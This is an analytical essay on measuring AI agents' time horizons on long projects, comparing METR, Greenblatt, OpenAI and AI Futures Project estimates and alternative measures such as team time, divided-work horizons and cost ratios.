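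Hobbyists have taken this kind of work further by recovering the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, for example to run old games on new machines. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that AI was now doing work that used to take volunteer teams years. That month, decomp.dev, one of the hobby's main websites, announced that it would close, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot attributed the success to an agent's ability to check its code automatically against the original game.

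"Years" here means calendar time, and volunteers work in the evenings. If five people each spend five hours a week on a game for three years, their combined fifteen years of volunteering come to 3,750 hours, or slightly less than two human-years of full-time work. One person working alone could need even less time, since five part-time volunteers also have to coordinate.

### Greenblatt's estimate

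In spring 2026, Greenblatt proposed a time horizon for jobs like these in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering). The estimate covers software tasks that need only ideas already on the internet and whose results an agent can check easily and cheaply. Greenblatt tentatively believed that on 1 March, the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if they could spend about as much as a person would cost. The 90% horizon was much shorter.

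Greenblatt's best guess was that horizons on these tasks were around 20 times as long as those on METR's suite, though a factor of well over 100 was also plausible. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four. The post's explanation is that an agent can write many tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them. A bad decision does little harm because failed tests expose it and the agent tries something else. AI companies can also train their models more on this kind of work because the results can be checked automatically.

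Greenblatt thinks it matters a great deal whether the agent can check its own work. Some tasks produce results that a company can score but the agent can't test while it works. Greenblatt expects agents to do far worse on these than on tasks they can test, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that are hard for anyone to score. Some software is also hard to improve gradually. If a program depends on a clever algorithm, or on many machines working at once, someone may have to get the design right before tests help much.

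The estimate rests partly on Greenblatt's own experiments. Agents worked on two software projects that Greenblatt rated at 3 to 30 person-years each. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions, and later had to remind the agents of their priorities, tell them to keep going, and ask them to clean up their code.

The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of their programs matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best free program of its type. The code quality was low.

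The agents did only part of each of these 3-to-30-year projects, so the projects don't count as completed jobs. Three months' work on a 30-year project would be less than 1% of it, and a year's work on a three-year project would be a third. Greenblatt did not reveal what the programs were, so nobody else can check the ratings.

In a third experiment, with a less impressive result, Greenblatt asked agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. Progress was easy to measure, but the agents achieved only what a strong professional would have done in a few days to slightly over a week. They mostly made small adjustments, chose poor ideas to pursue, and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish. So agents can get stuck on a task that requires good ideas, even if the results are easy to check.

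### A year at 50% and two days at 90%

Greenblatt also forecast that, at the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks that don't need new ideas would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days than months.

METR's formula allows both of these numbers, even though they look incompatible. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one year and a 90% horizon of two working days. That requires a slope *β* of about 0.46, roughly half what Kwa and colleagues found for real models. The agent would fail one in ten two-day tasks but complete about a quarter of ten-year tasks. Its success would depend much less on a task's length than on its other features, which fits Greenblatt's statement that differences between tasks account for most of the failures.

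It isn't yet clear whether the 50% forecast came true. METR's latest horizon, about a working week, comes from a different mix of tasks. If the horizon for easily checked software were still 20 times as long, it would be about five months, short of the forecast. At 100 times, it would be two years, at the low end of the forecast. But METR's new suite also includes more open-ended work than the old one, so the ratio from the spring may no longer apply.

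The individual cases are mixed. Agents now rebuild commercial games, which takes human-years of work by any reasonable count. But when Zhan and colleagues ran agents on the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, which agents can also check easily, even 128 agents passed only 28.8% of the tests within six hours. The forecast that reliability would stay low looks safer, since nothing published this year suggests that agents can complete month-long software projects nine times out of ten.

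### METR's November update

Faisal reports a horizon of one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months, both from METR's 20 November update. At that rate, the horizon would grow from one week to one human-year in about 20 months.

Kinniment and colleagues add in their post's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models did worse on costly tasks and on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful, but according to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a test design can meet the bar without being useful.

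A week-long horizon therefore doesn't mean the models can do a week of whatever METR's researchers do. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the post, expects that trends on tasks without a clear check will remain hard to establish. A practical reason is that an experienced researcher has to read each proposed test and decide whether it is any good, whereas a program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task overnight.

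METR found in earlier work that, even for ordinary programming, agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than having a program score it. An agent that passes every test may still have written code that nobody wants to maintain, as in Greenblatt's projects.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work and got a similar result. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

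### OpenAI's in-house figures

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its researchers use agents. One of them, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The second account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out two days before METR's update and gave success rates. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March.

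Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers used a median of $2,400 of AI a day, and some used up to $23,000. At $100 an hour, the median would pay for three people working eight hours each, so the agents did not fail for lack of money.

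Both accounts can be true, because an agent may complete some tasks that take several days and still fail at more than half of those that take an afternoon. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite in February. It solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

### Naam's argument and the replies

Naam's ratios between METR-style and in-house 80% horizons imply a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's own tasks and 9 minutes on Google's. Naam concludes that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam also concludes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

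The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. METR's 50% horizon of a working week is about 19 times as long. Judging by the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, METR's 80% horizon should be 7 to 10 hours, or 35 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So about half of Naam's gap comes from the choice of success rate.

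OpenAI's own figures also cast some doubt on slow growth. A rise from 23% to 46% in seven months nearly triples the odds of success. If success falls with task length as in METR's formula with a *β* of 1, the horizon doubled every 4.6 months. If it falls as gradually as OpenAI's 50% and 80% horizons suggest, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months. METR's estimate of 3.6 months is between the two. This is a rough calculation from two data points, and it covers a longer period than Naam's comparison. It could also understate progress, since researchers probably give harder tasks to better agents.

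Naam lists three objections from critics. The first is that Epoch AI's capability index, which Naam used to infer METR-style horizons, might be the wrong measure. This objection matters less now that METR has published its own horizons, because comparing those directly gives a gap of about the same size.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. There is little public evidence either way. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in November and concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there, but Anthropic had much of the evidence removed from the published report. Naam considers this irresponsible.

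The strongest of the three objections is that some in-house tasks may be impossible. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but a researcher may well ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If 10% of tasks were like this, an agent would need to complete 89% of the possible ones to score 80%, so its "80% horizon" would really be an 89% horizon. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 80%. A 46% success rate would change much less. With 10% of tasks impossible, it would rise to 51% of the possible ones. The objection therefore weakens Naam's 12-minute figure more than OpenAI's 46%.

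### Years, a week and a few hours

The same generation of models, or models a few months apart, can thus receive very different ratings:

| Source | Kind of work | Success rate | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, forecast for the end of 2026 | Easily checked software that needs no new ideas | 50% | Years to decades |
| METR, November 2026 | METR's task suite | 50% | About a working week |
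| OpenAI, October 2026 | Tasks from its own researchers | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| Naam, from OpenAI's figures | Tasks from its own researchers | 80% | About 12 minutes |

Errors in METR's human times can't explain much of the roughly 19-fold difference between METR's figure and OpenAI's. The largest shift in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

More likely, the ratings differ because they measure different people's time. METR's human times are for skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on the few tasks for which METR compared them. If OpenAI's two to four hours are what its own researchers would need, a newcomer might need 10 to 72 hours for the same tasks, a range with a working week in the middle. The agents at OpenAI and those in METR's tests could then be about equally capable, even though one rating is in hours and the other in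 days. In the spring, Greenblatt put the gap between METR's suite and AI companies' internal tasks at only a factor of two or three, which would leave even less of a difference to explain.

The gap between a week and several years has more to do with the kind of task. METR's suite includes many tasks in which an agent can't tell whether it is succeeding, while an agent writing a C compiler can test whether it builds programs correctly. The evidence for the long ratings is also weaker. METR's one-week estimate is based on success rates across a whole set of tasks, including the failures. People who publish demonstrations have usually chosen projects because they suit agents, and failed projects are less likely to be published.

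People also apply different standards for a finished job. A benchmark task counts as a success only if it passes every required check, while an OpenAI researcher wants something usable without further help. Carlini's compiler would fail a strict test of whether it can replace GCC, and the first versions of Cursor's browser would fail almost any test. Yet people cite both as examples of AI completing months or years of work.

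## How forecasts use time horizons of years

Some forecasters use these ratings to predict when AI will reach a milestone. They guess what time horizon the milestone requires, then extend METR's trend to that length. METR did this in 2025 with a horizon of one month, partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. Other forecasters have since used horizons of one year, ten years and 125 years.

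### The horizon needed to automate coding

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes better than the best people at every mental task during 2027. The timing depended on when AI could take over programming at the company developing it. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) called this milestone the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

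One of the two forecasting methods required AI to reach a certain 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. Nikola Jurkovic guessed that the required horizon was 1.5 months, with an 80% confidence interval from 16 to 4,000 working hours. Eli Lifland guessed ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

For real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives, Lifland's estimate was only six months. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that the ten-year figure is 20 times longer because METR's tasks may be a poor guide to real work. The ten years are therefore a reading on METR's scale, and Lifland did not think that programmers at AI companies do tasks that long.

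The other method first estimated when AI would reach a horizon of only about a month on projects with clear instructions and tests. It then added time for what such projects leave out, such as very large codebases and vague goals. Lifland's median guesses were 18 months of progress to reach the horizon and 24.5 months for everything else, including making the AI fast and cheap enough. Lifland trusted this method more because it estimated the gaps between METR's tasks and real work separately instead of raising the required horizon to cover them.

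AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) introduced a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Required 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 10 years |
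| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | Automated coder | 3 years |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 1 year |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | 125 years |

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Lifland told a reader on AI Futures Project's blog that he and Kokotajlo still disagreed because Kokotajlo would accept a lower success rate and thinks the relevant tasks take less time. Their time estimates differ partly, he said, because they count time differently when many people work in parallel. The counting method alone could make a large difference. A project that takes fifty engineers two and a half calendar years takes 125 human-years of effort.

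Kokotajlo also argues that the AI only has to automate tasks that are long enough for it to start improving faster than its tasks get longer. Lifland admits that he does not fully understand this argument.

Replacing Kokotajlo's time horizon of one year with Lifland's 125 years moves the forecast for the automated coder from October 2028 to December 2029. A 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months. In the model, the increase takes only 14 months because later doublings are quicker and AI speeds up AI research.

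### From a working week to a working year

The simplest forecast assumes a constant doubling time. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-year horizon of 2,000 working hours is a fiftyfold increase, or about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). That would take about 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or just over 39 months at the older doubling time of seven months. Counting from METR's November update, AI would reach a one-year horizon in July 2028 at the faster rate or in early 2030 at the slower one.

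This works only if an hour means the same thing at both ends of the calculation. For a 40-hour task, it hardly matters whether one counts solo time, team time or effort, because one person usually does the whole task. For the invoicing system from earlier, which would take one programmer a year, it matters a great deal:

| What counts as the system's length | Hours | Months until AI gets there, at 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
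|---|---|---|---|
| Longest piece for one programmer | 80 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Team time | 670 | 14.6 | 28.5 |
| Solo time | 2,000 | 20.3 | 39.5 |
| The team's effort | 2,670 | 21.8 | 42.4 |

At the faster rate, the forecast date for the same piece of software ranges from March 2027 to September 2028, depending on what is counted. This choice affects the date about as much as the choice between the two doubling times.

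*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) extends METR's trend to a 2,000-hour working year to study whether organisations will start building software with AI instead of buying it. The paper is unusually clear about the limits of this extrapolation. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' time horizons since 2023, excluding any model above 16 hours, and finds a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes seven doublings, or about 29 months at that pace, with a range of 23 to 35 months across the interval.

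Malo and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples of the models to see how much the projected dates vary. They point out that this variation reflects the choice of models, not uncertainty about METR's tasks, so the projected range will not show whether METR's long tasks have the wrong lengths. They call the result an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will replace products. The data end with models from April 2026, so the line runs to a length 125 times beyond the range METR considers reliable.

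The same paper describes a project for which different measures of human work give very different answers. The Craft suite is a set of twelve open-source programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. It grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development, and at least 61% of the changes credited an AI. COCOMO's simplest equation estimates that twelve programs of that total size would take about 700 human-years. In the project's own roadmaps, however, the median program is rated 50% ready for real work. METR's trend, by contrast, implies that AI is more than a year away from succeeding half the time at tasks that take a person a year.

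### Whether the horizon must become infinite

AI Futures Project expects the doublings to get faster. It argues that an AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, because there will be no length at which it starts to fail. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so at some point growth must be faster than exponential. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says a gradual acceleration seems more likely than a sudden jump.

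A person who runs a twenty-year project works on one stage at a time, using general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that has learned these skills may need few others to handle longer projects. Lifland's intuition is that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, although both are fivefold increases.

Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

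$$T_n = d\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

months. If *r* is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only *d*/(1 − *r*) months. Lifland and Jurkovic used an *r* of 0.9 for the case in which growth is faster than exponential. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months:

| *r* | One-year horizon | 125-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (doublings slow down) | 26 months | 84 months | Never |
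| 1 (steady) | 20 months | 45 months | Never |
| 0.99 | 20 months | 43 months | 30 years |
| 0.9 | 16 months | 26 months | 3 years |
| 0.8 | 13 months | 17 months | 18 months |

The slowest case takes twice as long as the fastest to reach a one-year horizon, but five times as long to reach a 125-year horizon. The forecast therefore depends more on *r* when the required horizon is longer.

Nobody has measured *r*. The AI Futures Model calls it the "doubling difficulty growth factor" and applies it to the computing and algorithmic progress each doubling needs, rather than to the months it takes. Lifland set it by judging how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what those judgments implied, and then gave a little weight to how well the result fitted past data. Lifland put the chance of faster-than-exponential growth at 45% in April 2025 and at about 90% by August 2026.

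Thomas Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for the time horizon eventually becoming infinite, but he warned in METR's January 2026 note on misreadings of the time horizon that there is little data on how quickly its growth would speed up. Changing this rate alone moves the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) raises the same problem and suggests that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to determine the rate.

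Two commenters on AI Futures Project's blog reject the argument itself. One wrote that a superhuman AI only needs a longer horizon than one person could achieve in a lifetime. A 40-year career is 80,000 hours, or 11 doublings from a working week. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, steady exponential growth would get there in a little over three years. The other commenter argued that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon could pass 1,000 years and then 10,000 without becoming infinite.

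Kokotajlo's answer depends on how a horizon is defined. Kokotajlo writes that the natural reading is the task length beyond which a company is better off hiring a person, and that an AI better than people at every length has no such limit. But METR defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, whether or not people would do better.

Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, pointed out that an AI can do far better than almost everyone on a set of tasks and still have a short time horizon. If only one person in 10,000 can do the tasks in an hour, and an AI succeeds at them 30% of the time, METR's method would give the AI a horizon of less than an hour on those tasks. The people METR timed also failed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, often because they gave up, so an AI could outperform them on tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon. Lifland would avoid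 this problem by assuming that the person always finishes eventually, which is hard to imagine for a 125-year task.

Even if the argument is correct, it also doesn't establish a date. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo was inclined not to read this as the start of the final acceleration, because progress on other benchmarks sped up too. A more likely cause was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. They could not keep expanding it at that rate, so the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, though this had not happened by November 2026.

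A better sign would be a flatter success curve, meaning that an AI's success rate falls less as tasks get longer. Lifland expects this to happen eventually, but said on AXRP that it might not have started yet. Kokotajlo worries that METR will stop measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time. Nobody could then tell whether horizons were heading for infinity or still growing steadily.

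### Growth from dividing the work

Horizons could also rise sharply without AI outperforming people. If Cotra is right that most projects of several human-years are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks only have to learn to divide projects and combine the results. Their horizon, measured in human effort, could then jump from two weeks to ten years or more, even if they were no better at tasks that one agent has to do alone.

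This claim and the argument for an infinite horizon can be right or wrong separately. Agents might divide large projects well and still get stuck on a single hard problem that takes a good mathematician a year. Or most large projects might not divide cleanly, so that agents improve steadily at long undivided tasks without a sudden jump.

A jump is less likely if dividing the work is itself the hard part, and Newman's experience at Scalyr and the gaps in the agent team's version of Lua suggest that it may be.

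METR's charts might not show such a jump even if it happened, because METR doesn't count an easily split job as one long task. As tasks get longer, a growing share of those that still qualify will be hard to split. The measured horizon could then grow more slowly while agents complete larger and larger projects.

Kwa also warned that a three-year horizon doesn't specify how much feedback the AI gets from a manager. A manager who reviews the work every Friday turns a three-year project into about 150 week-long stretches, and an AI with a one-week horizon and good notes might be able to complete each one. Without the manager, the AI would need a horizon of 6,000 hours, which is about seven doublings longer, or 26 months away at the recent pace. Kwa added that different reasonable ways of extending METR's tasks to such lengths could produce quite different trends.

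### The revisions of late 2026

AI Futures Project has since come to rely less on required horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now give the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and use time horizons and AI companies' revenue as alternatives. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

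On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

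The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The update's simple models extend trends in AI's research judgment, in how much it speeds up staff, and in the share of research tasks it has automated. None of these models requires guessing how many years of human work an AI must be able to do.

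## Other ways to measure capability on long projects

Suppose twenty people spend a year building a control system for a chain of warehouses. They work 40,000 hours in total, or 20 human-years, which costs $4 million at $100 an hour. The critical path takes four months, so no team could finish sooner. If AI agents built an equivalent system, they would have done 20 human-years of work, measured by the team's effort. By other measures that researchers have proposed, the same job would count as 30 to 2,000 hours.

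### Team time

Tom, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, suggested that the calendar time a large team needs for a task might reflect its inherent difficulty better than the time one person would need. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, as Cotra suspects, team time stays close to the time the hard parts take, while solo time grows with the project's size.

Cotra added that, if Tom is right, solo-time horizons should have started growing faster than exponentially in early 2026. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of this, but METR's suite leaves out jobs that are easy to split, where such growth would appear first.

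Companies record when projects start and end, so team time is easier to find than solo time. But the records give only how long a job took with the staff it had. The warehouse system took twelve months. Finishing it in four would take at least sixty people even if coordination took no effort, and nearly 5,000 under Putnam's fourth-power rule. Its team time is therefore between 667 and 2,000 working hours, depending on how much extra effort counts as reasonable. A usable definition would need to limit that extra effort, for example by using the shortest schedule that no more than doubles the total effort.

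Team time also hides the amount of work, as COCOMO's three 22-month projects showed, and because it is calendar time, it includes waiting. If the company had to test the system in a real warehouse for two months before continuing, the team time would rise by two months without the job becoming any harder for an AI.

### The divided-work horizon

In the discussion of Greenblatt's post on large software tasks, a commenter argued that if agents can use any amount of computing on a task, the human comparison should allow any number of people. Under this proposal, a project's divided-work horizon is the smallest *T* for which an unlimited supply of people could complete it if each person worked on it for only *T* hours.

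The commenter thought that many of Greenblatt's examples had a short one. Someone with a few days to help rebuild an existing program can pick a failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing code and run the tests again. The next person can start from another failing test. The commenter expected people working like this to write poor code and make many mistakes wherever there were no tests, but agents' programs have the same faults. On this measure, the agents' horizon on such tasks might be a few days or a week rather than months or a year.

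Greenblatt thought this was reasonably likely, but had assumed that agents could spend 1–100% of what people would cost, not an unlimited amount. Greenblatt therefore proposed a version that caps the labour available. An agent has a one-week horizon if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week. The team can use up to about 100 times the labour the task would normally need.

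The cap matters because people have to learn about a project before they can contribute. If this takes each person *r* hours, a stint of *T* hours leaves *T* − *r* hours for new work. The project then takes *T*/(*T* − *r*) times the normal labour. If the cap is *c* times the normal labour, the shortest possible stint is:

$$T = \frac{c}{c-1}\,r$$

Suppose newcomers need 30 hours to understand the warehouse project. With one-week stints, each person does ten hours of new work, so the project takes 4,000 people and 80 human-years. If the total labour can at most double, the shortest possible stint is 60 hours. If it can grow 100-fold, which is Greenblatt's cap, the shortest stint is 30.3 hours, and each person spends only 18 minutes of it on new work. The project would then take 2,000 human-years and cost $400 million.

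It would also take 33 working years if nobody can start reading until the previous person has finished. The critical path contains 667 hours of work that people have to do in order, and each person does only 18 minutes of it. A divided-work horizon of 30 hours therefore doesn't mean that a large team could finish quickly.

The formula assumes that nothing goes wrong when one person takes over from another. Ought's programming relay, in effect a test with ten-minute stints, showed how optimistic that is. Researchers could run more such tests on smaller projects. A one-month project done in one-day stints, with half of each day spent reading, would cost about $33,000 in wages. But researchers would have to repeat the project with new people for each stint length, and the results might not apply to a project 240 times as large.

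The main advantage of this measure is that it separates two reasons an agent might succeed on a long project. The agent may be able to sustain a year of connected work, or the project may need only small improvements that almost anyone could make after a few days. A rating in solo time is the same in both cases.

Greenblatt pointed out that ratings on the new scale would be harder to interpret. An agent that can match a team working in one-week stints might speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. If agents become unusually good at working from notes, the length of a person's stint could also be a poor guide to how an agent should divide its work. Greenblatt's simpler alternative was to keep measuring solo time and report a separate horizon for each kind of task.

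### What people and agents cost

A company choosing between people and agents mostly wants to know what each will cost. *Metrics of Agent Ability* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the ways to compare them. The simplest is to divide the cost of reaching a given result with people by the cost of reaching it with agents.

This ratio needs to include failed attempts. Erol and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham describes, define the "cost-of-pass" as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose agents can attempt the warehouse system for $200,000 and succeed a quarter of the time. The cost-of-pass is $800,000, so the agents are five times cheaper than the $4 million human team. Counting only the cost of the successful attempt would make them twenty times cheaper. If experts also have to spend 1,000 hours checking each attempt, the cost-of-pass rises to $1.2 million and the ratio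 falls to 3.3. These figures assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which is often untrue for agents.

The cost ratio works even when agents outperform people at everything, and it includes the computing budget, which time horizons often leave vague. The budget can make a large difference to a measured horizon. In a post that Cunningham quotes, the UK's AI Security Institute says that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

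Price is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. Human wages depend on the country and on how rare the skills are, and a cheaper AI model improves the ratio without adding any new ability. Price may not predict which tasks agents can do, either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, according to METR (2026). Kwa, who wrote that note, had expected price to be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours and did not know why it wasn't.

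In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for work with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same amount. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so their curves of progress against spending usually cross.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two experienced contributors gave answers implying that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then spent more than $10,000 running six agents that started from a recent record. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

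At METR's wage, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of human work. An agent with a $3,000 horizon can't do a $4 million project by running 1,300 times. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement. The first run finds most of those, and later runs find little.

These figures are uncertain, and they come from a single problem that people had already optimised heavily. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup was probably inefficient. The measure also suits projects that progress gradually better than a product like the warehouse system, which may be worth little until it works. Once agents do better than people at every budget, the curves no longer cross, so there is no expenditure horizon.

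The proposals give very different ratings for the warehouse system:

| Measure | Rating |
|---|---|
| Effort of the human team | 40,000 hours |
| Team time with the original twenty people | 2,000 hours |
| Shortest possible team time | 667 hours |
| Divided-work horizon, with up to twice the normal labour | 60 hours |
| Divided-work horizon, with up to 100 times the normal labour | 30 hours |
| Price of the human team | $4 million |
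| Human cost divided by agents' cost | 3.3 to 20 |

The longest rating in hours is about 1,300 times the shortest. That is just over ten doublings, or roughly three years of progress at METR's latest rate.

### Capability indices

Some measures avoid human time altogether. Epoch AI's capability index combines scores from many benchmarks by giving each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

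$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a\,(C - D)\big)$$

The index uses a method similar to the one Nguyen and Fithian used on METR's tasks, but with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Old models may score near zero on a new benchmark, and new models near 100% on an old one, but models released in between can be tested on both. Those models' results put all the models on one scale, so the index can continue after any single benchmark becomes too easy. This method doesn't require paying an engineer for two years or guessing how long a task would take.

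The index's units have no meaning by themselves, so a company can't infer from a ten-point gain whether an agent can now build its warehouse system. The index also can't measure the difficulty of a project that every model fails, because any sufficiently high difficulty would fit the results equally well. The two models that led the index still fell short in Epoch AI's own test of real work.

METR's horizon may be closer to such an index than it looks, since Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores matched it closely. Its advantage is that people can interpret the hours, but the hours are its least reliable part for projects of several years.

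Reliability can also be measured in "nines". An agent that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, which is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%. In the earlier example of fifty parts, going from two nines to three on each part raised the chance that all fifty succeed from 61% to 95%, although the success rate on each part rose by less than one percentage point.

### Speed-ups and human help

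One can also measure how much faster people finish real projects when they use AI. This includes factors that benchmarks leave out, such as unclear instructions and the time people spend fixing an agent's mistakes. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Many of the tasks in METR's randomised trial took about that long, but developers were slower with AI than without it. METR (2025) suggested that this was partly because agents do better on tasks a program can score.

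Trials like this are hard to run even on short tasks. If a trial compared ten projects the size of the warehouse system done without AI to ten done with it, the ten without AI would alone cost $40 million.

Surveying people is much cheaper, but their answers may be wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier studies had overestimated the benefit. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used a model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

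Companies can also count output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with the argument, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code. That assumption is doubtful because Carlini's agents often duplicated existing code.

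A speed-up is also different from autonomy. Suppose agents do 90% of the work on the warehouse system, and people do the remaining two human-years. Human effort falls tenfold. But if people have to do two months of the critical path, the project takes at least two months, so it is at most six times faster. If those two months consist of decisions that only people can make, the agents can't build the system alone.

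Counting how often people step in measures autonomy more directly, but there is little evidence for long projects. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt expects agents to benefit greatly from 15 minutes of human advice every so often, for example once a day. Agents often make mistakes that would be obvious to someone who knows little about the project, because they lose sight of its overall purpose. However, Greenblatt also found that agents were not very good at using advice.

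If agents worked on the warehouse system for sixty days, a person's 15 minutes a day would come to 15 hours, or less than 0.04% of the team's 40,000 hours. What the person did in that time could still determine whether the project succeeds, as Carlini's idea for splitting up the kernel job probably did. Reports of the number of hours should therefore also describe what the person did.

Researchers could collect much of this information from records that agents already keep. In a February 2026 study published in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by METR's technical staff to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains. Similar transcripts from a long project would show when people corrected the agents and how much work the agents did between corrections.

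### What to report about a multi-year result

Since no single number covers all of this, anyone who announces that agents have done years of work should report several facts about the project. Anthropic's compiler shows which ones are easy to supply:

| Item | Anthropic's compiler |
|---|---|
| Human effort for an equivalent product | About a year, according to Greenblatt |
| Team time | Unknown |
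| Way of dividing the work | By failing tests, later by files of the Linux kernel |
| Who divided it | Mostly the agents, but Carlini for the kernel |
| Method of checking | Test suites and comparison with GCC |
| Success rate | Unknown, since it is a single project |
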